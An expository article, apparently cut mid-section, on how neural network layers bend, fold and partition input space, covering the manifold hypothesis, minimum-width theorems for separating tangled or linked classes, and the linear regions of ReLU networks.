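# Topological and geometric accounts of how neural networks bend and partition input space, and why they have not scaled to large models

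## Layers, representations and data manifolds

Topological and geometric accounts of neural networks try to explain a trained network by what it does to shapes. Each input to a network, such as a photograph, is a list of numbers, so it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Inputs that belong together, such as all photographs of cats, form a shape in that space, and the network bends and folds this shape as the inputs pass through it. Many networks also divide the input space into pieces and act on each piece in a very simple way. From about 2014, researchers used both facts to study networks small enough to draw, then tried to extend the results to large ones, with much less success.

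### What a layer does

A neural network is a chain of layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another in two steps. It multiplies the list by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed list of biases, which together make an affine map. Then it applies an activation function to each resulting number separately. For a single unit, Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, write this as

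h_i = σ(w_i · h + b_i),

where h is the output of the layer before, w_i holds the unit's weights, b_i is its bias and σ is the activation function. A unit is one entry of the layer's output, and the number of units is the layer's width. Training consists of adjusting the weights and biases until the network's outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples.

An affine map can rotate, stretch, flatten and shift a shape, but it cannot bend a straight line. Applying several affine maps in a row is equivalent to applying a single one, so a network without activation functions could do no more than one affine map, however many layers it had. All the bending comes from the activation function. Older networks mostly used smooth S-shaped functions such as tanh, which maps every number to between -1 and 1. Later ones mostly used the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive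 numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU unit is on for a given input if its output is positive and off if it is zero.

A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers it produces for that input. A layer of width 3 represents each input as a point in three-dimensional space. In a classifier, a network that assigns labels, the last step usually divides the final representation space with a flat cut, such as a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. The earlier layers have to arrange the classes so that a flat cut can separate them. The same cut corresponds to the decision boundary in input space, which can be very crooked. This boundary divides input space into decision regions, each a set of inputs that receive the same label.

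### A network with two units

Olah's essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* (2014), an early statement of the approach, includes an example in which each input is a single number x. Class A is the interval [-1/3, 1/3], and class B consists of two intervals, [-1, -2/3] and [2/3, 1], one on either side of A.

One unit cannot separate these classes. Its output only rises or only falls as x increases, so a threshold on that output cuts the line at one point. Any such cut either splits A or leaves one half of B on A's side.

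Two ReLU units are enough to separate A from B. Let h1 = ReLU(x - 1/2) and h2 = ReLU(-x - 1/2). For every x in A, x - 1/2 and -x - 1/2 are both negative, so all of A maps to the point (0, 0). The right half of B maps to the h1 axis, between 1/6 and 1/2 from the origin, and the left half maps to the same distances along the h2 axis. The line h1 + h2 = 1/12 separates the origin from both halves of B. A final affine step can compute h1 + h2 - 1/12 and assign class B when the result is positive.

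| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Representation (h1, h2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < -1/2 | off | on | (0, -x - 1/2) | -x - 7/12 |
| -1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1/2 | off | off | (0, 0) | -1/12 |
| x > 1/2 | on | off | (x - 1/2, 0) | x - 7/12 |

The column of representations in the table shows the first layer bending the straight line of inputs into a right-angled corner, with the middle stretch collapsed into the corner point. The rows show the network partitioning the line into three intervals and applying one affine function to each, with slope -1, 0 or 1. Both describe the same function. The line bends exactly where a unit switches on or off, and stays straight between switches. With tanh units, the line would become a smooth curve with no linear pieces, so the description in terms of bending applies to every activation function, but the partition requires functions like ReLU.

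The intervals on which the network is linear meet at -1/2 and 1/2, but the label changes at -7/12 and 7/12, where the output crosses zero, so these intervals differ from the decision regions. Each row also has its own activation pattern, the list of which units are on. Two units could have four patterns, but "both on" never occurs because no x is both above 1/2 and below -1/2. Counting the patterns that occur in a larger network is a problem with its own literature.

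### Topology and geometry

Geometry deals with lengths, angles and curvature. Topology deals with the properties a shape keeps when it is stretched or bent without tearing or gluing. Two shapes are homeomorphic if a continuous one-to-one map with a continuous inverse takes one onto the other. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022), in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, give the standard example of a tea cup and a ring doughnut. They add that a doughnut and a knotted tube are also homeomorphic, although deforming one into the other in three-dimensional space would require cutting it. Whether two shapes are homeomorphic does not depend on how they lie in the surrounding space. A classifier has to deal with both the shapes and how they lie in that space, since two simple shapes can still be hard to separate.

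Betti numbers describe part of a shape's topology as counts. b0 is the number of connected pieces, b1 the number of loops around a hole, b2 the number of enclosed voids, and so on in higher dimensions. A filled disc has b0 = 1 and b1 = 0. A ring also has one piece, but b1 = 1 because a loop that runs once around the ring cannot shrink to a point. The surface of a sphere has b0 = 1, b1 = 0 and b2 = 1 because any loop on it can shrink to a point and the surface encloses one void. For real data, where only sample points are available, researchers estimate Betti numbers using persistent homology. Shapes with the same Betti numbers can still differ topologically. For example, a point, an interval and a disc all have one piece and no holes, but no two of them are homeomorphic.

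The two-unit network shows how coarse Betti numbers are. Its first layer is not a homeomorphism, since it sends the whole interval [-1/2, 1/2] to a single point. But A still has one piece after the layer and B still has two, so the step that makes the classes separable leaves the Betti numbers of both unchanged. The layer changes the geometry by bending the line into a corner in the plane. B's topology changes only in the last step, when the sum h1 + h2 lays the two arms of the corner on top of each other. Both halves of B then cover the same interval [1/6, 1/2], and b0 drops from 2 to 1.

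### Do real data lie near a manifold?

To apply the same ideas to photographs rather than intervals, researchers need to assume that photographs also form sets with a definite shape. They usually assume the manifold hypothesis. A manifold of dimension d is a set that looks like flat d-dimensional space close to any of its points. For example, a circle is a one-dimensional manifold, and the surface of a sphere is a two-dimensional one. The survey *Manifold learning* (2023) defines the hypothesis as the assumption that the data come from a probability distribution concentrated on or close to a d-dimensional manifold inside a D-dimensional space, where d is usually much smaller than D. The number d is called the intrinsic dimension, and the manifold is called the data manifold.

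Whiteley and colleagues illustrate the idea with greyscale photographs of a car, taken every 5 degrees around a full circle. Each picture has 384 × 288 pixels and is therefore a point in a space of 110,592 dimensions, but only the camera angle varies. When they projected these points onto the three directions in which the pictures differ most, the points lay along an irregular loop. Topologically, the data set is a ring, with b0 = 1 and b1 = 1.

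There are more general reasons to expect such structure. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, repeat two from Goodfellow and colleagues (2016). Every natural image has close neighbours, reached by small changes in contrast or brightness, and pixels drawn at random almost never form a natural image. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, say that the constraint usually comes from physical laws. They also cite an empirical finding that image patches of 3 × 3 pixels, which are points in nine dimensions, lie approximately on a two-dimensional surface, the Klein bottle.

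Pope and colleagues then estimated intrinsic dimensions from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. They obtained between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs with 150,528 pixel values each, depending on how many neighbours they used, and 7 to 13 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. As a check, they made artificial pictures of dogs with a generator in which only ten inputs could vary, and the estimate settled near 10. The ability of networks to learn from a few thousand pictures also suggests, indirectly, that the intrinsic dimension is low, because the number of examples needed to learn a manifold, or a well-behaved boundary between classes on one, grows exponentially with that dimension.

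Critics of the manifold hypothesis mostly accept that data is low-dimensional but dispute that it lies on a manifold. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) uses two examples to show that neither property implies the other. The letter Y is one-dimensional but is not a manifold, because no neighbourhood of the fork looks like a piece of a line. A sphere of dimension 999,999 is a manifold but is not low-dimensional. In *Topological Singularity Detection at Multiple Scales*, von Rohrscheidt and Rieck (2022) call points like this fork "singularities" and argue that they often carry information, so smoothing them away is a mistake.

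Another objection to the hypothesis is that the data may lie on several manifolds instead of one. A single manifold in the sense of the hypothesis has the same dimension everywhere, but it probably takes more variables to describe a handwritten 8 than a handwritten 1. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, estimated the dimension of each class and found that it varied widely between classes in five of six image collections. They also tested whether the classes are disconnected. A generator that continuously transforms one connected cloud of random noise can only produce a connected set of images, so if the classes are disconnected, a separate generator for each class should do better with the same amount of computing. On MNIST, using one generator per class lowered a standard error score for image quality (lower is better) from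 19.1 to 13.5, while splitting the images into random groups instead raised it to 23.7. On CIFAR-100, which has few pictures per class, the split by class made the score worse. The evidence favours several separate manifolds for the simpler collections, like the separate pieces of class B in the interval example.

In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the vectors that four language models use to represent tokens, the word fragments they read, lie on a gently curved manifold. On such a manifold, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows as a fixed power of r. The growth rate changed abruptly around many tokens, and the test rejected the hypothesis in all four models. The test cannot distinguish a true singularity from very sharp curvature, so a rejection could mean either.

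The dimension estimates are also less reliable than they look. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the common nearest-neighbour estimators underestimate the true dimension by more as it rises. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) estimates about 97 dimensions for MNIST, using an estimator built on diffusion models, a type of image generator. That is still far below the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so the claim of low dimension holds. But a resource requirement that doubles with each dimension is about 10^26 times larger at 97 dimensions than at 10.

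Finally, the bare hypothesis puts very little constraint on finite data. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that, for any finite table of distances, some smooth, closed, two-dimensional surface reproduces it as closely as one likes, if the number of handles and the amount of bending are unlimited. The hypothesis therefore restricts the data only when the manifold's volume and bending are limited. Fefferman and colleagues bound the volume and also the reach, which is the distance within which every point has a unique nearest point on the manifold. Given these bounds, their algorithm can decide from random samples, up to constant factors, whether a manifold that fits the data exists. The survey *Manifold learning* describes such tests as not practically useful at present, because nobody knows the right bounds for a set of photographs.

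At least for images, the evidence therefore supports the claim that data are low-dimensional better than the claim that they form a manifold. "Data manifold" is best taken as a loose name for a low-dimensional set that may have several pieces, forks and sharp points. We can still study the connected pieces and holes of a class in such a set, but arguments that assume smoothness or the same dimension throughout are less well justified.

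### The hope for a full picture

The table above explains the interval network completely, because it gives the output for every possible input and shows why the label changes where it does. Olah's essay suggested that drawings could do the same for networks with only a few units per layer, letting people "completely understand the behavior and training of such networks". If the manifold hypothesis holds, an image classifier has the same kind of task as these small networks, which is to separate tangled manifolds, and the drawings would show a small version of that task.

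Later authors pursued both forms of the idea. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of Deep Neural Networks*, criticised explanations that follow a single picture of a cat through the layers. They wanted to track how the shape of the whole manifold of cat pictures changes, or that of each of the ten manifolds of handwritten digits. According to *Origami in N dimensions* (2022), feed-forward networks (whose layers pass results only forwards) make classes separable mainly by folding the data manifold into dimensions it did not occupy before, much as the two-unit network folds its line into a plane. For the partition, Huchette and colleagues suggest that one could interpret a ReLU network through what it does on each of its linear pieces, though they add that researchers are only beginning to answer the questions this raises.

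## How narrow layers limit the separation of classes

The interval classes needed two units, although each input had only one dimension. Olah's *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology* gives a similar example in the plane, where class A is a disc of radius 1/3 and class B is a ring around it, between radii 2/3 and 1. He claims that a network needs a layer of at least three units to classify these points correctly, no matter how many layers it has. Later authors extended this limit to other activation functions and to higher dimensions, where two classes can also link like the rings of a chain. They also found several simple ways to avoid the limit, and large models use most of them.

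### The disc and the ring

Olah's proof treats layers with two inputs and two tanh units. Such a layer does three things to the plane:

1. It multiplies each point by the weight matrix W. If the determinant of W is not zero, W has an inverse, and both W and its inverse are continuous.
2. It adds the biases, which shifts the whole plane. Shifting it back reverses this.
3. It applies tanh to each coordinate. Tanh is continuous and strictly increasing, and its inverse is continuous between -1 and 1, so this step maps the plane one-to-one onto an open square.

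Each step is a homeomorphism onto its image, so any chain of these layers is too. B's image therefore remains an unbroken band around A's image, however deep the network is. The output step must separate the two images with a straight line, but no such line exists, because any half-plane that contains the whole band also contains everything the band encloses.

The remaining case is a weight matrix with determinant zero. It flattens the plane onto a line or a point, so points that differ only along some direction land on the same spot. Any straight line through A's image also crosses the surrounding band, which is B's image. Flattening in any direction therefore makes some points of A and B coincide, and no later layer can separate them.

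A third unit makes the classes easy to separate, and the arithmetic is simplest with ReLU units. An equilateral triangle fits between the two classes, with its sides touching the disc and its corners touching the inner edge of the ring. Each unit measures how far a point lies beyond one side of the triangle. All three outputs are zero on the disc, and at least one is positive at every point of the ring, so their sum separates the classes.

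Olah also trained a network with a single hidden layer of two units on this data. It could not fully separate the classes, but it still reached about 80% accuracy. He described this kind of compromise as an easy way out. The network pulls the classes apart and stretches the tangled part as thin as possible, so it misclassifies only the few points in the thin part. He expected such a network to have very large derivatives there, and he linked this to the finding that tiny changes to a picture can make a good classifier mislabel it.

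This possibility worried him because it could make the topology irrelevant in practice. A network can come arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy while leaving a tiny piece of one class tangled with another. His intuition was that this shortcut would fail, because training tends to get stuck when the architecture cannot really solve the problem. He also suspected that linear separation was too strict a requirement. When he replaced the last layer of some trained MNIST classifiers with a vote among each image's nearest neighbours, their error of 1% fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Such a vote could label the disc and the ring in the original plane without untangling them.

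### The minimum width

Olah's proof leaves out ReLU, which is not one-to-one. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2018) covers ReLU with an argument about level sets. A level set is the set of inputs for which a function has a given value, such as a decision boundary. The result applies to networks with n ≥ 2 inputs, hidden layers of at most n units, and an activation function that is uniformly continuous and can be uniformly approximated by one-to-one functions. ReLU qualifies because its flat half can be replaced with a curve that rises very slightly. No such network, at any depth, can approximate a function that has a level set with a bounded piece. The ideal boundary between the disc and the ring is a closed loop, which is bounded, so no network with two-unit layers can approximate it.

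In the proof, Johnson first changes the weights and the activation function slightly so that every matrix is invertible and the activation is one-to-one. The hidden layers together then map the input space homeomorphically onto an open set, and each level set corresponds to a flat slice through that open set. Because such a slice has no edge points and the level set is closed, any non-empty level set must extend to infinity. The rest of the proof shows that this remains true of any function such networks can approximate.

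Johnson illustrated the result with a browser tool for training small networks. A network with six layers of two units learned a boundary that almost surrounded the inner class but left open a narrow neck extending past the data. Adding layers can narrow the neck but cannot close it. A network with one layer of three units easily learned a closed loop.

One more unit than there are inputs is also enough in general. Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, proved that ReLU networks of width d + 1 can approximate any continuous function of d inputs with a single output, and that width d is too small. In their construction, d units carry the input x unchanged from layer to layer, and the extra unit carries a running value y. Each layer replaces y with the larger or the smaller of y and some affine function ℓ(x), using identities such as

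max(y, ℓ(x)) = ℓ(x) + ReLU(y - ℓ(x)).

Enough of these steps can approximate any continuous function to the required accuracy, but the depth can be enormous. Their bound on the number of layers grows like (D/δ)^(d+1), where d is the number of inputs, D is the diameter of the domain, and δ is a distance over which the function changes by less than the allowed error. If δ is a tenth of D, the bound is on the order of a thousand layers for two inputs and 10^101 for a hundred.

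The threshold is also exactly d + 1 for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of replacing them with zero, according to the survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026). *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation* (Yang, Zhou and Zhou, 2025) shows that for leaky ReLU and four smoother related functions, the minimum width lies between d + 1 and d plus the number of outputs.

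All these results require the error to be small at every input. *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (Kim, Min and Park, 2023) proves that if only the average error has to be small, the minimum width is the largest of the number of inputs, the number of outputs and 2. For the disc and the ring this gives 2, so a deep enough ReLU network with two-unit layers can make the misclassified share of the points as small as one likes, although never zero. This confirms Olah's worry that a snag need not reduce accuracy much. The topology rules out only perfect classification, so any larger shortfall must come from limited depth or from training.

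### Networks that flow

Olah's essay also suggested supplementing ordinary layers with a new kind, a learned vector field that pushes points through space. Neural ODEs, which appeared four years later, work in much this way. They start from the residual network, or ResNet, in which a skip connection carries each block's input around the block and adds it to the block's result: h_(t+1) = h_t + f_t(h_t). If the steps become infinitely small, the sequence of layers turns into a differential equation, dh/dt = f(h, t), and the network moves each input along a continuous path.

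In *Augmented Neural ODEs*, Dupont, Doucet and Teh (2019) proved that a neural ODE is a homeomorphism, because two paths can never cross. In one dimension, for example, it cannot send -1 to 1 and 1 to -1, because the two points would have to pass through each other. A ResNet can, because its points jump in finite steps. In d dimensions, a neural ODE with a linear output cannot separate a ball from a shell around it.

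However, a neural ODE is trained only on sample points, and its flow can move the inner class through the gaps between them. Dupont and colleagues observed this in two dimensions, where the flow first pressed the disc against the ring and then pushed it through. The resulting flows were so contorted that the equation solver needed many more steps, and they classified new points poorly, particularly in slices of the plane left out of training. When the researchers appended zeros to each input to give the flow extra dimensions, the network lifted the disc out of the ring with an almost straight flow.

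They also tested the extra dimensions on real images, comparing models with equal numbers of parameters. Test accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% on MNIST, from 81.0% to 83.5% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and from 53.7% to 60.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Dupont and colleagues attribute these gains to simpler flows, which extra dimensions produce even when the classes are not tangled, so the gains do not show that one class of images surrounds another. *Embedding Capabilities of Neural ODEs* (2023) generalises their impossibility result by proving that, under conditions that include full-rank weight matrices, neural ODEs without extra dimensions cannot represent any function with a critical point, such as a peak or a valley.

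### Linked rings

Narrow layers can also fail to separate two classes when neither surrounds the other, as in Olah's example of two linked rings in three dimensions. Ren and Lim (2026) develop this example into a general theory in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*. They keep every layer as narrow as the input because extra dimensions can undo almost any tangle and so hide the effects of depth, activation function and skip connections.

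They measure the tangle with the linking number, a whole number that counts how often one closed curve winds around another. Suppose x(s) and y(t) trace out closed curves X and Y in three dimensions, with velocities x'(s) and y'(t). The Gauss integral then gives their linking number L:

L = (1/4π) ∫∫ [x'(s) × y'(t)] · [x(s) - y(t)] / |x(s) - y(t)|³ ds dt.

For every pair of points x on X and y on Y, the direction from y to x is a point on the unit sphere. The integral adds up the area these directions sweep as x and y travel around their curves, with a sign for orientation. Dividing by 4π, the area of the sphere, gives the number of times the directions cover it. Two rings linked once have linking number 1 or -1, depending on the directions of travel, and two rings lying side by side have linking number 0. The Betti numbers are the same in both cases, because they describe each ring by itself.

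The linking number stays constant while the curves move, as long as they never touch, because a whole number cannot change continuously. If a plane separates two curves, each can shrink to a point on its own side, so their linking number must be 0. A network that separates linked rings therefore has to change their linking number from ±1 to 0 somewhere, without ever making points of different rings coincide. Ren and Lim prove that no layer of an ordinary ReLU network of width 3 can do this:

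- An invertible affine map is a homeomorphism of the whole space, and can only change the sign of the linking number.
- An affine map without an inverse flattens space along some direction v. Sliding one ring along v does not change its image. If the images of the two rings did not meet, the ring could slide along v as far as one likes without hitting the other ring, so the rings could not have been linked. Flattening linked rings always makes them intersect.
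- For the activation function σ, let every point x move in a straight line to σ(x). Two points from different rings differ in some coordinate, say x_i < y_i. Because σ never decreases, σ(x_i) ≤ σ(y_i), so x's coordinate stays smaller than y's until the very end of the movement. The rings never collide on the way, and their linking number stays the same.

The argument for the activation function only requires that σ acts on each coordinate separately, is continuous and never reverses the order of two numbers. Tanh and the sigmoid function meet these conditions, and so does ReLU, even though it merges points. A function that always decreases adds only a mirror reflection, which at most changes the sign. The theorem also holds in higher dimensions, for closed manifolds of dimensions m and n in a space of dimension d = m + n + 1. The disc and the ring are the case m = 0, n = 1 and d = 2, with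 a point of the disc linked to a circle in the ring.

### Folding

The linking number can change if the activation function does reverse the order of some numbers. The absolute value is the simplest example, since it folds the number line at zero and lays the negative half on top of the positive half. A ReLU network with a skip connection can compute it exactly:

|x| = x + 2 ReLU(-x).

For positive x the second term is zero, and for negative x it adds -2x, which gives -x. The skip connection supplies the x, and an ordinary ReLU branch supplies the rest. Ren and Lim use this fold to separate two linked rings without ever leaving three dimensions:

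| Step | First ring | Second ring |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (cos t, sin t, 0) | (0, 1 + cos s, sin s) |
| Fold the second coordinate | (cos t, abs(sin t), 0) | (0, 1 + cos s, sin s) |
| Replace the second coordinate y with 1 - y | (cos t, 1 - abs(sin t), 0) | (0, -cos s, sin s) |
| Fold all three coordinates | (abs(cos t), 1 - abs(sin t), 0) | (0, abs(cos s), abs(sin s)) |

The first fold unlinks the rings. It turns the first ring into a half-circle, which the curve traces out and back, leaving no loop for the second ring to pass through. The remaining steps make the two curves linearly separable. After the last step, the second coordinate plus the third minus the first is at least 1 on the second ring and at most 0 on the first, so a plane separates them.

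Other common components can fold space too. GELU, an activation function widely used in language models, behaves like ReLU for large inputs but dips slightly below zero for moderately negative ones. An affine step can place the data around the bottom of this dip, where GELU folds them much as the absolute value does. The attention mechanism of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, mixes information from different tokens using weights that depend on the input. In an example from Ren and Lim, two tokens are both the same number x, and the weights are chosen so that the output is x plus a term that drops from about 1 to about 0 as x passes -0.14. The drop outweighs the rise in x, so the output falls and then rises again, which makes a fold. Their transformer has no skip connections, so the fold does not depend on them.

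### Training on linked rings

To test the theory, Ren and Lim trained width-3 networks on 6,000 points from two slightly thickened linked rings. They compared ReLU with GELU at depths of 3 to 20 layers, and plain ReLU networks with ResNets at depths of 3 to 8, using 30 random starts for each setting.

| Network | Depths | Mean accuracy at the depths reported | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3–20 | 50.3–84.3% | 92.8% |
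| GELU | 3–20 | 52.8–91.2% | 100% at depths 5 to 12 |
| ReLU, compared with ResNet | 3–8 | 64.8–83.9% | 92.3% |
| ResNet | 3–8 | 96.6–98.5% | 100% at every depth |

The best runs agree with the theorem, since plain ReLU networks never separated the rings and the other two types sometimes did. But GELU's mean accuracy never exceeded 91.2%, which is below ReLU's best run, so most GELU networks did not separate the rings even though they could have. With either activation function, 20-layer networks did little better than guessing, because very deep, narrow networks are hard to train. ReLU's ceiling near 92% does not follow from topology alone, because Kim and colleagues' theorem implies that a deep enough ReLU network of width 3 can get arbitrarily close to 100% accuracy on classes that fill some volume. Ren and Lim describe the 92% figure as a ceiling under their training protocol.

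They also tracked the rings through each layer of the best run of each network type. In the ReLU network, the smallest distance between points on different rings fell from 0.83 to 0.06 after one layer and to 0.00 after two, so the network had pushed the rings into each other. In the GELU network and the ResNet, the linking number was 0 after the first layer, and the rings then moved steadily apart. This is fairly direct evidence that networks able to fold learn to unlink the rings.

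The results are weaker in higher dimensions. For two linked spheres in five dimensions, the best plain ReLU network of width 5 reached 98.6% accuracy, and ResNets reached 100%. Ren and Lim explain that the tangled region takes up a much smaller share of the volume in five dimensions than in three, so errors there have little effect on accuracy. To increase that effect, they placed many linked pairs in the same space. With 50 pairs, GELU networks reached 84.8%, ResNets 80.9% and plain ReLU networks 80.2%. With 10 pairs, ResNets did worse than plain ReLU networks, at 85.4% against 87.9%. In theory, ResNets and GELU networks are equally able to unlink the spheres, so the theory cannot explain the gap between them.

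### Links between photographs

Ren and Lim then looked for links in CIFAR-10, where each photograph is a point in 3,072 dimensions. Linking numbers of loops only exist in three dimensions, so they first used principal component analysis (PCA) to project the photographs onto the three directions in which they vary most. They connected nearby photographs of the same class into a graph, took closed loops from each graph, and computed the Gauss integral for pairs of loops from different classes. They repeated this 11 times with new random variations of the photographs. Of the 45 pairs of classes, 27 were linked in more than 70% of the runs. Deer and dogs were linked in 91% of runs, while frogs and ships were linked in 18%.

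They also trained convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, and limited every layer to 3,072 numbers so that none was wider than the input. In networks of medium depth without skip connections, the best non-monotonic activation function beat the best monotonic one by 1.2 percentage points on deer and dogs (90.8% against 89.6%), but by only 0.1 points on frogs and ships. The difference disappeared when they added skip connections, as the theory predicts. Across all pairs, the more often two classes were linked, the more often networks confused them, with a correlation of about 0.48. The average distance between the classes gave a correlation of 0.41.

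This evidence is thin, and Ren and Lim call it correlational. Deer and dogs look alike, which could explain both the confusion and the overlapping point clouds that contain linked loops. The projection may also create many of the links. In a control with 20 random projections, they found links in 31 to 43 of the 45 pairs, compared with 21 under PCA. They also report that GELU's lead over ReLU on birds and deer was largest near a detected link, at 6.5 points. Only 31 test photographs were that close, so the lead amounts to about two photographs. The experiment shows linked loops only in three-dimensional projections of the photographs, although the lay summary on the conference page for *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* describes the tangles as "hiding in real photos".

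### Do these limits reach large models?

In a space with many more dimensions than the data, classes cannot link. An m-dimensional manifold sweeps out a set of m + 1 dimensions as it shrinks to a point. In d dimensions, that set can normally avoid an n-dimensional manifold, perhaps after a small nudge, whenever m + 1 + n is less than d. Two loops can therefore link in three dimensions but can always be separated in four. Two 10-dimensional manifolds can link in 21 dimensions but not in 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2 language model (2019). Olah cites the related result that any n-dimensional manifold can be untangled in 2n + 2 dimensions, which is 22 for a 10-dimensional manifold.

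Real images are far beyond this limit, according to the estimates of intrinsic dimension. Two ImageNet classes of dimension 43, the highest estimate by Pope and colleagues, could link in 87 dimensions, but the photographs have 150,528. Even with the estimate of 97 for MNIST, two classes could link in 195 dimensions, compared with 784 pixels. The dimensions of two CIFAR-10 classes would have to add up to 3,071 for the classes to link in their original space. Olah thought it unlikely that images of cats completely surround images of dogs, though he considered higher-dimensional links plausible.

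Even if two classes were linked in the input, a large model would have several ways to separate them. A layer with one more unit than the input has dimensions is enough in principle, and skip connections, attention and GELU each make folding possible at the original width. Transformers usually combine skip connections with attention, and many also use GELU or a similar function. Hanin and Sellke noted that if every layer receives the original input and can pass its result straight to the output, hidden layers of a single unit can approximate any continuous function. This works because each unit of one very wide layer can become a layer of its own.

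A network does not always learn a separation that it can represent. Ren and Lim tested this with ten pairs of linked three-dimensional spheres in seven dimensions and plain ReLU networks of increasing width. At width 8, where the obstruction disappears in theory, mean accuracy was 86.7%, slightly lower than the 87.9% at width 7. It rose to 95.4% at width 14 and 99.6% at width 35, so the benefit of width was gradual, with no jump at the theoretical threshold. In a similar test in five dimensions, networks of width 20 averaged 98.5%, and adding skip connections or GELU made little difference. Both tests suggest that topology predicts performance poorly once a network is several times wider than its input.

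The theory is most useful where inputs are low-dimensional. For example, networks that simulate molecules start from the three coordinates of each atom and turn them into 64 to 384 features. Ren and Lim offer their theorem as a topological reason for this practice.

Ren and Lim answer the objection about width by arguing that wide models also contain narrow maps. They name the projections inside attention heads, the compressed middle of some residual blocks, and latent bottlenecks. At such points they recommend GELU or similar functions, skip connections, attention or a little extra width. Each attention head in the smallest GPT-2 model does reduce the representation from 768 numbers to 64. But the theorem applies when the whole representation has to pass through narrow layers, and a transformer adds the output of its heads to a skip connection that carries all 768 numbers past them. For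 two classes to link inside a single head's 64-dimensional space, their dimensions would also have to add up to 63.

The reply is stronger for autoencoders, which compress each input into a short code and then reconstruct it. Suppose an autoencoder reduces its input to d numbers in its first affine step, then uses only monotonic layers of width d until its final affine step. It cannot make classes linearly separable if they are linked within a d-dimensional flat subspace, however many dimensions the input has. This limit does not apply to an autoencoder that folds the data in wide layers before compressing it.

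## How ReLU networks divide the input space into linear regions

The limits on narrow layers come from treating a network as a deformation of its input space. A ReLU network of any width can also be described exactly by how it partitions that space. Composing piecewise linear functions gives another piecewise linear function, so, as *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out, every feed-forward ReLU network is piecewise linear. Conversely, according to Huchette and colleagues, Arora and colleagues (2018) proved that a ReLU network with at most log2(n + 1) hidden layers, rounded up, can represent any continuous piecewise linear function of n inputs with a single output. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that means at most 10 hidden layers, although they may have to be very wide.

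### Hyperplanes that bend

A ReLU unit in the first layer switches between on and off where w · x + b = 0. With two inputs this equation describes a line, with three a plane, and with n0 inputs a hyperplane, which is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The unit is on for inputs on one side of the hyperplane and off for inputs on the other.

A unit in the second layer also has a hyperplane, which is flat in the space of first-layer outputs but usually bent in the input space. For example, a network with inputs x1 and x2 might have first-layer units h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(x2) and a single second-layer unit g = ReLU(h1 + h2 - 1). The first-layer units divide the input plane along its axes into four quadrants, and g applies ReLU to a different affine function of x1 and x2 in each.

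| Quadrant | h1 + h2 - 1 | Where g switches |
|---|---|---|
| x1 > 0, x2 > 0 | x1 + x2 - 1 | on the line x1 + x2 = 1 |
| x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0 | x1 - 1 | on the line x1 = 1 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0 | x2 - 1 | on the line x2 = 1 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | -1 | nowhere, g is always off |

The boundary of g runs vertically up to (1, 0), diagonally to (0, 1), and then horizontally to the left. It bends exactly where it crosses an axis, because a first-layer unit switches on or off there, which changes the function that g receives. The pieces join because h1 and h2 are continuous.

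The same thing happens in any ReLU network. Within each region defined by the earlier layers, those layers act as a single affine map, so the boundary of a later unit is flat there. In the neighbouring region the map is different, and the boundary continues at another angle. Such a boundary is conventionally called a bent hyperplane. Gaines and Bi (2026) note in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that it can intersect itself or consist of several separate pieces. In one of their examples, three first-layer lines form a triangle, and the boundary of a second-layer unit is a closed ring of six straight segments around it. The three-unit network that separates the disc from the ring has a decision boundary of this kind.

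### The affine map of a region

An activation pattern determines both a region and the affine map on it. For a given input, let D1 be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each first-layer unit that is on and a 0 for each one that is off. Applying ReLU to W1 x + b1 then gives the same result as multiplying it by D1. For a network with two hidden layers and an affine output step, with D2 defined in the same way for the second layer,

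f(x) = W3 D2 (W2 D1 (W1 x + b1) + b2) + b3 = T x + t,

where

T = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1,

t = W3 D2 W2 D1 b1 + W3 D2 b2 + b3.

As long as x moves without switching any unit, D1 and D2 stay the same, and so do T and t. In the example, with output f = g, T is (1, 1) and t is -1 where all three units are on. Where only h2 is off, T is (1, 0) and t is still -1.

For a fixed pattern, each unit also contributes one linear inequality in x, which requires x to lie on the side of the unit's boundary that matches the pattern. The inputs that satisfy all these inequalities form a polyhedron, so many authors call linear regions polytopes. The region is convex, so if two inputs have the same pattern, every input on the line segment between them has it too.

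Three units allow eight patterns, but only seven occur in the example because g cannot be on when both first-layer units are off. The output is zero in all four patterns with g off, so they share one affine map. Huchette and colleagues count each pattern as a region, which gives seven regions here. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, instead define a linear region as a largest connected set on which the function is linear, which gives four. This definition never gives more regions than there are patterns, so an upper bound on patterns holds for both counts.

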